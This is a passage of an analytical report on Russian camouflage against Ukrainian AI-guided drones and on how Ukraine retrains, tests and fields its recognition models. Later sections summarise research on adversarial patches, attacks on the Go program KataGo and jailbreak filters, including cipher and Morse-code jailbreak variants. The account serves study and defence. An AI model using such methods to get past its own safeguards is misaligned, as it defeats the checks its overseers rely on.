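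It is doubtful that the paint was meant to fool AI. Newdick groups it with the tyres, as a way to confuse image-matching weapons. Naval News' *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea* took it as an attempt to make Ukrainian drone operators misidentify their target. Sidharth Kaushal, who studies sea power at the London defence think tank RUSI, agreed in RUSI's *Russia is painting dark stripes on its warships* that it could deceive the operator of an explosive sea drone. That explanation seems more likely, because painting a ship to look shorter is an old way to mislead people trying to identify it.

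Of the three cases, only the ships offer a direct comparison between sensors. Sutton's *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared* compares two recordings of the patrol ship Sergei Kotov. The black paint on the bow and stern is obvious in the picture from an ordinary camera but not noticeable in infrared footage from a Ukrainian drone. This is an observation rather than a prediction, though it covers only one ship and one infrared camera.

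### Striped trucks

Russian truck crews had good reason to try new defenses in May 2026. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that the open-source project Oko Gora counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks. Since 21 May, Russia had also restricted cargo traffic on the main road linking it to Crimea through occupied Ukraine.

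According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a KAMAZ truck in black-and-white stripes on 30 May. A day later, the Russian article *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (www1.ru, 2026) described the pattern as a defence against the optics of the American-made Hornet drone. Ukraine had been using the Hornet since the spring, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. If the first Hornets arrived in March, Russian crews took at most about three months to try a visual defence, which is one of the few intervals in this contest that can be even roughly dated.

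The Hornet's software can pick out possible targets for the operator to confirm or change, which lets one person supervise several drones. The stripes are more likely to protect the truck while the drone is searching than during its final dive, as Newdick suggests. If the software draws no box around the truck, an operator watching several video feeds may never look at it closely. Once somebody has selected the truck, how the software labels it hardly matters. Bold stripes might even help the drone then if its terminal guidance follows strong contrast, as the guidance on Russia's Molniya does.

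By 1 June Newdick had collected photographs of two designs, one of fairly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls, on both KAMAZ and Ural trucks. In both designs the paint covered even the wheels. Russian crews were probably trying several designs at once, so Ukraine probably faced a mixture of patterns from the start rather than one after another. Only two days separated Newdick's article from the first report of a striped truck, which left little time for a Ukrainian update against the stripes and a Russian reply with swirls. Brave1 also says that Russia is "continuously testing new camouflage".

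RAND could not put an upper limit on how long a defender takes to notice a hiding trick. In this case, pro-Russian bloggers published photographs of the trucks within days and explained what the paint was for. Ukrainian engineers therefore didn't have to discover that the trucks existed, though they still had to find out how often their software missed them. They can't count on that much help with a trick that is less striking in photographs.

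The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) repeats Humphreys's view that any one pattern will soon stop working, though new paint then restarts the cycle. The stripes are therefore a weak defence in the long run but may be useful for some weeks or months, depending on how quickly Ukraine can gather the thousands of images he thinks retraining needs.

### Did the painted trucks survive better?

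Nobody seems to have published figures that show how fast the two sides answer each other. Neither army appears to have released strike data from July to November 2026 that separate painted trucks from plain ones, and most public statements on the subject date from the first days of June.

The most confident claim came from Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said on 3 June that his crews would hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He may well be right, but he gave no numbers, and a commander has good reason to tell the enemy that its camouflage is useless. He was also describing strikes in general, most of which involve a person who can see the vehicle.

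Russian commentators quoted by Charter 97 were hardly more enthusiastic, and their doubts are more telling because they had no obvious reason to criticize their own side's idea. One channel thought the stripes unlikely to affect current algorithms but said only practice would show whether they worked. A blogger noted that the paint is useless if a person is flying the drone. Another channel, Two Majors, joked that it could help only a truck driving in a herd of zebras.

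In a small experiment, Two Majors also gave a picture of a striped truck to three AI systems (Perplexity, Gemini and Grok), and all of them identified both the truck and the camouflage. This is good evidence that stripes don't defeat machine vision as such. It is weaker evidence about the Hornet, because the three systems run on large computers in data centres and worked from a still photograph, whereas a drone has to run a much smaller model on a moving and often distant view. The channel asserted that the Hornet's simpler software would cope too, but had not tested this. The experiment does suggest that paint will become less effective if drones come to carry larger models.

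A useful comparison would need the share of painted trucks in the traffic and their share among the trucks hit. If a tenth of the trucks on a road had stripes but only a twentieth of the burned ones did, the paint would have roughly halved the risk, provided the two groups drove at similar times and places. Strike videos alone can't supply these figures, because Ukraine publishes its hits, and trucks that the software overlooked don't appear in any video. The analyst would also have to separate drones that searched with a recognition model from those a pilot flew all the way. The May count of 60 burned trucks isn't a fair baseline, because the traffic restrictions and the growing drone campaign changed the risk for every truck on those roads.

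In July 2026 the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab wrote that remote human operators still flew the battlefield drones. It expected AI to take on more of the work as drones multiply, and deceptions like this one to become more common. If so, the stripes may have received poor reviews in June partly because they appeared too early, when people were still watching most of the screens.

### What a move costs each side

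Paint appears to cost less than updating the AI it is meant to fool, which takes thousands of labelled pictures and some skilled engineers. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, told France 24 that paint was a relatively quick and low-cost tool for Russia in the short term. Tyres may be even cheaper. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* called them a low-cost and rapidly improvised countermeasure, but noted that nobody knew how well they worked.

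Painting a large fleet can take more work than retraining a model, because crews have to paint every truck separately while engineers can copy a finished model to any number of drones. Some made-up but moderate figures show the difference. If two soldiers need two hours to paint a truck, each truck takes four hours of work. Labelling 5,000 pictures at one minute each takes about 83 hours, and three engineers working for a week add another 120, for a total of roughly 200 hours. On those figures, Russia does less work than Ukraine as long as it paints fewer than about 50 trucks. Painting 1,000 trucks would take 4,000 hours, about 20 times as much work as the retraining, and the crews would have to do it again for the next pattern.

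A truck driver's hour is easier to spare than a machine-learning engineer's, so the real break-even point is probably well above 50 trucks. The retraining figure also leaves out the work of testing the new model and installing it on the drones. And the comparison assumes that one round of retraining covers the whole truck fleet, which may not be true if every crew invents its own design. Varying the designs this way would take Russia no extra resources.

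A shortage of pictures may slow Ukraine the most. More than 60 burned trucks in three weeks is about 20 a week on those two highways. If one in ten had stripes, and the film of each strike gave 50 usefully different pictures, engineers would collect about 100 pictures a week and need 20 weeks to reach 2,000. The true rate could be much higher, because reconnaissance drones also film many trucks that nobody attacks. Painting only a few trucks costs Russia little and gives Ukraine few pictures to learn from. Painting many would protect more cargo but also give Ukrainian engineers the pictures they need, so the deception is hard to use widely for long.

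A trick that fails can still cost the other side money. Marijan describes the stripes as part of a war of attrition, in which each side collects small advantages and makes the other waste resources. Drone makers have found several ways around jamming, but Meduza points out that these make drones much more expensive to produce. Similarly, if cheap painted stripes led Ukraine to add a thermal camera to every drone that lacks one, Russia would have gained something even if the stripes never protected a truck.

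### Are the programmers chasing endless patterns?

Newdick applies Moore's worry to the trucks. He writes that developers can train algorithms quickly in a digital environment and add pictures from real use, but it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an infinite supply of patterns. Ukraine has at least three ways to avoid training algorithms on every new pattern, but each has a drawback.

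Ukraine can respond to the striped paint by relying on people. A person can spot a striped truck far more easily than a dull green one, so Newdick thinks the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the vehicle, even through a camera. Ships in dazzle paint had the same problem in the First World War. According to Charter 97, submarines attacked them more often because they were easier to see. The easiest response to the stripes is probably a message telling drone operators to look out for them, which takes minutes and requires no retraining. But an operator who has to inspect every road personally can't supervise many drones, which was part of the software's purpose.

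Painted stripes don't hide an engine's heat, so Marijan expects them to offer very little protection against drones that rely mainly on a thermal camera. Sutton's footage of the Sergei Kotov supports this, at least for ships. Newdick is slightly more cautious, saying that infrared sensors "may not" have trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, adds that the protection depends on how a drone combines its thermal and visible-light cameras, and on whether the vehicle's crew has also used thermal camouflage or paint that reduces the heat signature. Russia could try those next, though hiding the heat of a running truck engine is much harder than painting stripes.

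Ukraine can also use the pattern against the Russians who painted it. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so Newdick suggests that engineers could train a drone to look for the stripes and treat anything that carries them as hostile. A Russian crew would then be worse off than with no paint at all. Crews might also be slower to adopt the next design if they expected Ukraine to use it to find them.

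This last reply is the most satisfying of the three and probably the riskiest. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may also flag harmless things that resemble it, such as the logo on a civilian van or the printing on a wall. Brave1 says that a human always authorises a strike, and an attentive operator should catch most errors of that kind. Russian crews could also exploit such a model by painting stripes on a burned-out wreck and leaving it beside the road as a decoy.

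## How does footage from the front become a new model on a drone?

Before Ukraine can retrain a model to recognise striped trucks, somebody has to film the trucks, pass the video to engineers and mark the trucks in it. The engineers then train the model, test it, shrink it to fit a cheap chip and load it onto drones. Afterwards they need to find out whether it works.

Much of this runs through Delta, the Ukrainian armed forces' battle-management system, which puts reports from drones, other sensors and soldiers on a shared digital map. Delta's AI team, Avengers, started as a volunteer group in 2022 and now belongs to the Ministry of Defence. According to CSIS, the team first labelled video from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to recognise passing Russian vehicles. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer passed the cameras, so the team switched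 to drone video. This showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes and resolutions, and the team had to build a new dataset even though nobody had tried to deceive the old models.

### Recording and transfer

Video from a strike drone can survive the explosion because the drone sends it to the pilot during the flight, and equipment on the ground can record it. Many FPV drones send analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution, and interference can add static. If the model on the drone processes the picture before transmission, engineers who train on recordings are using somewhat different pictures from the ones the model will process. If jamming cuts the video link half a kilometre from the target, the recording stops there and misses the stretch in which the drone steered itself. Reconnaissance drones stay in the air longer and usually come back, so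 they probably supply most of the useful pictures.

Units can share their video live, so it arrives almost at once instead of waiting for somebody to upload it from a memory card. Vezha, Delta's streaming system, lets several people watch one drone's feed together and log what they find. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, gathers feeds from more than 15,000 drone crews, its founder told Reuters in December 2024.

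Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that different units and databases often hold separate parts of the data, which makes it hard to assemble. Security can also slow sharing, because the video that trains a model may show where a unit operates and how it chooses its targets. Ritters (2026) reports in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that the data grows by more than five terabytes a day.

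Russia seems to have more trouble at this stage. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that the Russians were still trying to develop a system like Delta and had relied heavily on Western servers, which limited how much drone footage they could save. Ukraine uses cloud storage outside the country. Russia's disadvantage may not last, since China would probably provide storage in return for money or useful data.

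### Selection

Nobody can watch all of this video. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, says that its detection system processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month. To help analysts choose what to watch, the software ranks live streams by how much is visibly happening, so a feed that shows fighting or a column of vehicles ranks above one that shows a nearly empty field. Analysing recorded video takes a lot of computing power, so the team saves this for the hardest footage, such as low-resolution film from high altitude.

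Engineers keep only a tiny share of the frames for training. Avengers Labs, the platform through which the ministry shares its training data, holds about 5 million labelled frames. At 30 frames a second, they would make about 46 hours of continuous video, while OCHI alone had collected 2 million hours by the end of 2024. Leaving out most frames does little harm, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. It is more serious to leave out useful frames, which the ranking makes more likely when an enemy is hiding vehicles.

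### Labelling

An AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Walrus told Euromaidan Press that labelling data, cleaning it and training the model always take the most time and money. In his experience, good data and labels matter far more than the quality of the model.

The ministry did not have enough people to label its footage, so volunteers and private companies helped. Without shared rules, one person might draw the box around a tank and the net above it while another draws it around the hull alone, which gives the network contradictory corrections for similar pictures. Avengers wrote formal labelling standards to prevent this. Under these standards, labellers also consider the resolution, the season and the metadata, which is information stored with a video, such as its time and place.

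The team used these standards to build what it calls its "universal military data set". Because the labels are consistent, engineers can extract a smaller set for a particular job, such as recognising vehicles in winter from a certain height.

At one minute per frame, labelling 5 million frames would take one person about 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Labelling a few thousand pictures of one new disguise is a much smaller job, and finding the pictures is likely to take longer than labelling them.

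Avengers also developed models to help analysts label footage. Labeling goes much faster if such a model suggests the boxes and an analyst corrects them, but the model may miss a disguised truck, and a tired analyst may then approve the frame as empty. In the next round of training, the network would learn to treat the disguised truck as background, which is worse than never having had the picture.

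Companies can also buy labelled footage. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, offers more than 500,000 hours of it to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The labels cover aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not disclose where the footage came from.

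At 30 frames a second, that much video contains about 54 billion frames, so either software did most of the labelling or most frames have no labels. The collection could still give a new model a good general grounding, but it is less useful against the latest trick. The company announced the collection about two weeks after the first report of a striped truck, so it can contain few, if any, pictures of the stripes.

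### Training without taking the data away

Companies can train models on the ministry's footage only inside a closed, secure platform. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained the procedure in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. Developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, but they can't copy or extract the footage. Presumably they can take the trained weights away, since the model would otherwise be no use on a drone. A manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its product's camera, resolution or flight altitude.

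This saves a small company from collecting millions of frames, but it may make mistakes harder to diagnose. An engineer who can't browse the pictures freely might learn that a model misses 30% of trucks but not that most of the missed trucks were under nets.

Companies also have to apply, and the ministry checks that they have no Russian owners or managers, own no business in Russia, are not under sanctions and do not operate in occupied territory. This delays a company's first model more than its later updates. By late September 2026, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using Avengers Labs and three products tested there were in use on the battlefield, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, provides ordinary and thermal pictures of aerial targets, especially Shahed attack drones. More than 100 companies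 have access to it, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

Training the model probably adds little delay. Engineers usually start a recognition model from existing weights, and training a small network further on a few thousand pictures often takes only hours.

### Access for British companies

Britain was the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs. President Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes data from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI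 training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. She writes that it contains more than 5 million labelled frames and sensor data on millions of detected objects.

British companies can't download the data either. Ritters described an online portal that opened in March with "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage, but the Ukrainian ministry describes a closed system. The ministry runs the platform, so its description is probably more reliable.

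Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to avoid endangering soldiers still fighting. The delay limits how much outside engineers can speed up the response to a new trick. If the delay were a month, a British company could still help with a lasting weakness, such as poor recognition at dusk, but its work to counter a new paint scheme would start a month late. The British plans go beyond fast updates, as a defence source told Janes (2026) that the UK was considering using the data for decision support as well as target identification.

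### Why makers prefer small, specialised models

Small models can run on cheap chips and be retrained quickly. Avengers also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate on drone video than a single comprehensive model. Another National Guard developer, known as Jack, told Euromaidan Press that detecting a Shahed from far away is a different task from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal tracking at night is different from tracking with an ordinary camera by day. A small network has a limited number of weights, so it makes sense to use all of them for the task its drone will perform.

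A specialised model can fail when the scene changes. Senior Lieutenant Oleksandr Vorobiov, deputy chief of air defence in Ukraine's Third Army Corps, described a case in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), the transcript of a panel held in April. Most Shaheds flew high, so the AI on interceptor drones had learned from very many examples of a Shahed against the sky, and it did well. When a Shahed came down to about 50 metres, the interceptor viewed it from above against a forest, and the AI could not recognise it, though a person still could.

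According to Vorobiov, Shaheds returned to low altitude because interceptors were destroying too many of them higher up and Ukrainian radar could not detect them near the ground. Russia did not need to know anything about the Ukrainian model to defeat it this way, and may have done so by accident.

Having many small models also multiplies the work of an update. If a manufacturer uses separate models for daylight, thermal cameras and long range, it may have to retrain and test all three to counter a new decoy.

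### Validation

A model can score well on its training pictures by relying on accidental details, so engineers need to test it on pictures it has not trained on. Avengers keeps a validation set that does not overlap with the universal set. If a model is supposed to detect a particular Russian tank, the validation set includes that tank in other colours, under camouflage, hidden in a bush and beneath an anti-drone net. The team also uses the set to measure false positives, where the model detects something that isn't there.

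The training and validation footage has to be strictly separate. If one frame of a video were used for training and the next for validation, the test would mostly show that the network could recognise the same tank in the same field a moment later.

The team also has to add examples of each new trick to the validation set. A set finished in April 2026 would probably contain no striped trucks, so a model that missed every striped truck could still get an excellent score.

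This affects how to read the ministry's main performance figure, that its AI detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. Calculating that share requires knowing the total number of targets. If the total comes from human labels, it leaves out the targets that people also missed, and the true share is lower.

The figure has also barely changed. The ministry had already reported about 70% for enemy equipment in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*. The ministry may be repeating an old result, or the models may have improved while the footage became harder, in which case retraining has kept performance level.

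Testing on a range takes longer than testing on stored pictures. At Iron Range, the ministry's testing ground, manufacturers can try new products alongside military experts. Iron Range conducted more than 550 tests in its first year. Ukraine has more than 500 companies making FPV drones alone, so that is about one test per company per year, and most retrained models probably reach the front without a range test.

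### Shrinking the model

At 30 frames a second, a chip has about 33 milliseconds to process each picture before the next one arrives. Manufacturers can meet that limit by using a smaller network, feeding it smaller pictures or storing its weights less precisely. A network with 7 million weights takes up 28 megabytes if each weight uses four bytes, and 7 megabytes if each uses one. Many chips can also do less precise calculations faster.

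Each of these savings can make the model less accurate. Storing weights less precisely changes most of them slightly, so a truck that scored just above the threshold may now score just below it and no longer get a box. If engineers halve the width and height of the picture, a distant truck that was 20 pixels long shrinks to 10, leaving much less detail to distinguish it from a van. Engineers therefore need to repeat the validation on the finished version, preferably on the chip the drone carries. A company that sells drones with three different chips has to do this three times.

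Better chips would relieve the problem. One of the first joint projects under the British agreement is to explore low-power AI chips for drones. If it succeeds, manufacturers could run larger models without draining the battery.

### A week of recordings, then a remote upgrade

Zvook, the acoustic network with the one-week update, covers about 20,000 square kilometres with stations that cost around $500 each. Each station has a microphone, a curved dish that concentrates the sound and a computer the size of a shoebox. The software first separates possible threats from cars, birds and people, then identifies the type of aircraft from its sound. A detection typically appears in Delta within 12 seconds, and CSIS puts the false positive rate at 1.6%.

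The week covers only the time the team needs to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. Training, testing and remotely upgrading all the stations take extra time, though possibly not much.

Zvook's stations stay in one place with a data link, and one team can upgrade them all. They keep listening after the upgrade, so engineers can soon find out whether it worked.

A new type of attack drone is also unlikely to go unnoticed. Radar may track it, and civilians can report it through ePPO, an air-defence app with about 200,000 active users. If nobody stops it, it explodes. The team can use this evidence to learn that a drone flew past a station that failed to recognise it.

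### Why strike drones are harder to update

An FPV drone is destroyed when it hits its target, so software updates matter only for drones that haven't flown yet. Ukraine produced 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, an average of more than 12,000 a day, so a manufacturer can distribute a new model by installing it on new drones at the factory. But if drones take four weeks to get from the factory to their first flight, this method adds four weeks to the response time.

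A unit could avoid the wait by updating its stock by cable. Suppose it has 200 drones and a soldier needs ten minutes to unpack one, connect it to a laptop, load the file and check that the drone still works. Updating them all would take one soldier about 33 hours. That's manageable once a month but a serious burden every week, especially for people who also have to fly the drones.

Sending the file by radio can be impractical. A drone in a box is switched off and can't receive it, and some drones have no modem. A control link may be too slow, because it only has to carry commands such as turn or climb, which need very little data. At 10 kilobits a second, a 7-megabyte model would take more than an hour and a half to send, which is longer than a small quadcopter can stay in the air. The enemy could also attack a remote update channel.

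The many drone manufacturers use different cameras, chips and software, so one company's corrected model won't necessarily run on another company's drone. Separate guidance modules reduce this problem. The Fourth Law had integrated its module with dozens of drone manufacturers by March 2025, so a single new version could serve many types of drone. Encryption protects the software on a captured drone, but it probably also prevents a unit's own programmer from changing the model, so the unit has to wait for the manufacturer.

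New weights are much easier to distribute than new hardware. The Ukrainian company ZIR System makes a kit with a camera, a computer and a recognition model, and fitting it to a new type of drone can take several weeks to a month.

The models that analyse video inside Delta avoid most of these difficulties. If they run on central computers, engineers can replace a model once for every video stream. The updated model could then detect a painted truck in a reconnaissance drone's video, and a pilot could fly an older strike drone to it. This works only while both drones have a link, so it doesn't help a drone that searches alone.

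Any delay in this chain puts people at the front at risk. Viktoriia Honcharuk, a former combat medic who represented the Third Army Corps on the same panel as Vorobiov, said that an AI model will always need more teaching because tactics change so fast, and that "the lag while you're teaching is somebody's life lost".

### The misses that nobody notices

Soldiers can report many failures directly to manufacturers, such as a drone diving into an inflatable tank. But nobody reports a truck that the software overlooks, so the better a disguise works, the fewer pictures of it reach the engineers.

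The selection stage can make this worse. If the ranking of live streams depends on what the model detects, a road full of disguised trucks will rank as low as an empty field, and analysts will be less likely to watch it. Images of those trucks are then less likely to be labeled and used to train the next model. RAND's refusal to put an upper limit on detection time therefore makes sense.

Checking a random sample of footage helps because the choice of footage doesn't depend on the model. But confirming a low miss rate takes a lot of checking. If analysts check 1,000 randomly chosen streams and find no missed vehicles, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of streams contain one. At 100,000 streams a month, up to about 300 could still contain missed vehicles.

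Analysts can also estimate how many vehicles both they and the model have missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. A person searches some footage without seeing the model's boxes, and the analysts compare the two lists. Here is an invented example:

| | Model marked it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person found it | 42 | 18 |
| Person missed it | 28 | 12 (estimated) |

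The person found 60 vehicles, and the model had marked 42 of them, or 70%. If the model marks 70% of all vehicles, there were about 100 in total, since it marked 70. The two lists together contain 88, so the person and the model both missed about 12. The 18 that only the person found are the most valuable, because engineers can use them for training straight away.

The estimate assumes that the person and the model miss vehicles for unrelated reasons. That's fairly reasonable for zebra stripes, which are obvious to people. But a good net hides a truck from both, so the method would underestimate the number of netted trucks.

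Ukraine may already have an easier way to get such examples. People who watch streams in Vezha keep a log of tanks, destroyed vehicles and artillery strikes, with screenshots attached. When they log a truck that the software left unmarked, the entry contains a human-labeled picture of the miss. Engineers could find these misses just by comparing the log with the model's output. Strike drone pilots could collect similar examples with a button that saves the last 30 seconds of video.

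An army could use a larger model to check the output of a drone's small model, as the Two Majors experiment with a striped truck suggests. It could run the larger model overnight on the day's recordings and send every disagreement between the two to a person. The check would miss disguises that deceive both models and would take a lot of computing power, but nobody would have to suspect a problem first.

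Alerts are most useful when they compare independent evidence, and Delta already combines drone video with intercepted communications and civilian reports. A sudden fall in the number of trucks detected on a road is more suspicious if intercepted Russian messages still mention convoys there. Somebody should then watch the footage from that road, including the parts where the software found nothing.

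Most of these remedies require people to watch video that the model has classed as uninteresting, which is the work the software was supposed to save. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have computer vision as soon as possible. If fewer people watch the feeds as a result, the logs will contain fewer of the misses that engineers need, just as the models start making more of the decisions.

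## Does retraining remove a weakness or only the last trick?

Retraining can work almost perfectly against a trick that engineers have already seen. Zhang and colleagues tested this with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. They trained a model to find vehicles in radar scenes and label each as one of ten types. It scored 57% on mean average precision, a measure that rises when a model finds more of the objects, draws boxes around them more accurately and labels them correctly.

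The trick was a corner reflector, a cheap three-sided metal object that sends radar pulses straight back. A reflector only a foot wide appears as a bright spot large enough to obscure nearby objects. The score fell to 32% when the researchers added these spots to the centres of the vehicles, then rose to 56% after they retrained the model to deal with the spots. They concluded that reflectors would be a poor choice for an enemy, partly because a bright spot also attracts attention.

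This was an easy test, though. The researchers simulated the reflections by computer and used one size of reflector, placed in the middle of the vehicle both times. They didn't test whether an enemy could fool the retrained model by moving the reflectors or using bigger ones. They expected a large enough reflector to hide a vehicle completely, and retraining can't help a model find a vehicle that isn't visible in the image.

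An enemy might exploit the retraining. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect on the original model. But if most vehicles in the new training data had a bright spot in the middle, the network may have learned to treat the spot as a sign of a vehicle. A reflector in an empty field could then work as a decoy.

### Why a replacement model has much the same weakness

If retraining covers only one trick, an army might prefer to replace the whole model. Transfer limits how much this helps. In their picture-sorting test, Zhang and colleagues also tried attackers with only partial knowledge of the model:

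| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| Its design and training data, but not its weights | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and blurred pictures to train on | 20% |

Unless they had an exact copy of the model, the attackers trained a stand-in, computed patterns against it and used them on the real model. We can use their results to estimate roughly what happens when a defender swaps models, by treating the stand-in as the old model and the real one as its replacement. A replacement with the same design and data but new weights would be about 10% accurate against patterns made for the old model. Changing the design and data as well would raise that only to 18%. The attack had lowered accuracy by 65 points, and replacing all three would recover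 ten of them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep spare models. The defender splits its training pictures into several parts, trains a separate model on each, fields one and keeps the others in case the enemy steals the fielded model. With the pictures split among three models, accuracy was 10–12% against an attacker who knew neither the models' design nor their training data. One model trained on all the pictures scored 18% against the same attack. The three models did worse because each had learned from less data, so the researchers suggested the method only where theft of the model is very likely.

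Those attacks altered whole pictures, but patches that cover only part of an object transfer too. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) made 280 patches and tested them on 28 detectors, most from the YOLO family, which Russia's V2U drone also uses. Patches made with larger models usually transferred better than those made with smaller ones. An enemy therefore doesn't need to match the small model on a drone's chip, and might do better with a large public one. Some detector designs resisted the patches better than others, so the choice of replacement matters.

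Newer detector versions have not solved the problem. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches made to fool one detector also worked on others, both between YOLO versions and between YOLO and a detector with a quite different design.

Stripes of ordinary paint on a truck may confuse several models, whatever their weights, simply if none of them has trained on striped trucks. Ukrainian companies that train on the same government footage probably share many such gaps, but one set of labelled pictures would help them all retrain.

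### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Zhang and colleagues did not study what happens when attacker and defender keep responding to each other. One of the most thorough experiments on this question used Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, but researchers had already trained an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a trick that amateurs can easily counter.

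KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022, and later versions stopped losing to the original attacker. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against those versions. One won 91% of its games with a trick that didn't involve rings. The developer added examples of the latest attacks to the training in February 2024, but another attacker still beat the May version in 75% of games, using a bigger and more oblong ring.

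The researchers also ran nine rounds of their own, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. Only 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker. The rest were against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well.

After the ninth round, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 81% of its games against KataGo with yet another kind of ring.

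The nine rounds helped somewhat. The fresh attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 possible continuations before each move, which is already enough for superhuman play, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds, which had much more training, still won 59% at 4,096 continuations and 42% at 65,536. More computing before each decision therefore helped, but a cheap drone has little computing power to spare.

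These results bear on countermeasure time, which the simple model of updating treated as fixed. If each round of retraining made the next trick harder to find, the defender would gradually pull ahead. In Go, retraining had this effect only when KataGo searched deeply. With a shallow search, a fresh attacker learned to beat the ninth version sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the program before retraining.

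Tseng and colleagues also trained a replacement Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network quite unlike KataGo's usual one. A retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5%, so the old trick still worked occasionally.

The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, which favours fast updating. Over their nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. But each of KataGo's defences covered the rings it had trained on and failed on slightly different ones.

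The Go attackers could also play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of the program, which a truck crew usually can't do. A crew that paints its trucks to fool drones learns mainly from which trucks are destroyed, and often can't tell whether a recognition model or a human pilot found them. The Go result therefore probably overstates how easily crews could find new paint schemes that fool a retrained model. It is a better guide to an enemy who has extracted a working model from a captured drone, or who practises on a similar public one.

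### What engineers can learn from one example

Another experiment looks much better for the defender. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce harmful material it has been trained to refuse. They thought developers should watch for new jailbreaks and block each type quickly rather than look for a perfect defence. This is close to the argument for updating drones.

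The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, and the researchers used these to retrain a filter that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot. Retraining cut the success rate of new jailbreaks that used the same strategies more than 240-fold. The researchers also tested variants that were not in the training examples, such as disguising requests in Morse code instead of a simple cipher. The retrained filter cut the success rate of these variants more than 15-fold.

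Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. When the researchers repeated the one real example instead, jailbreaks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the familiar strategies and the variants. With the full set of generated prompts, the figure was about 1.3%. A different defence, which started from the same examples but searched prompts for telltale strings of text, did very well against the familiar strategies but much less well against the variants.

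The two experiments differ mainly in what the attacker could do after the fix, so they don't show that chatbots are easier to defend than Go programs. Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance, so nobody studied the new filter to find a way past it. Tseng and colleagues trained their attackers against the improved Go program. Both teams found that a fixed trick was easy to block.

Peng and colleagues also assumed that developers can find successful jailbreaks by reviewing the chatbot's output afterwards. An army has no such record of a truck that nobody saw. They add that fast responses suit cases where a single failure does little harm, which fits a missed supply truck better than a strike on a civilian bus.

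### When the attacker gets another turn

Later work confirmed that filters can catch up quickly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing filters stopped as few as 12% of the jailbreaks they had not trained on. Its system stopped all of them after a median of two updates. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a system that started with no stored examples raised its detection rate from 3% to 80% after processing about 90 hostile prompts.

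AdaptiveGuard flags out-of-distribution prompts, and it caught 96% of them. Drone software with a similar feature could flag an unfamiliar-looking object on a road, even without identifying it, and give analysts a reason to watch footage they might otherwise skip. It is unclear how well this would work on small, blurry vehicles.

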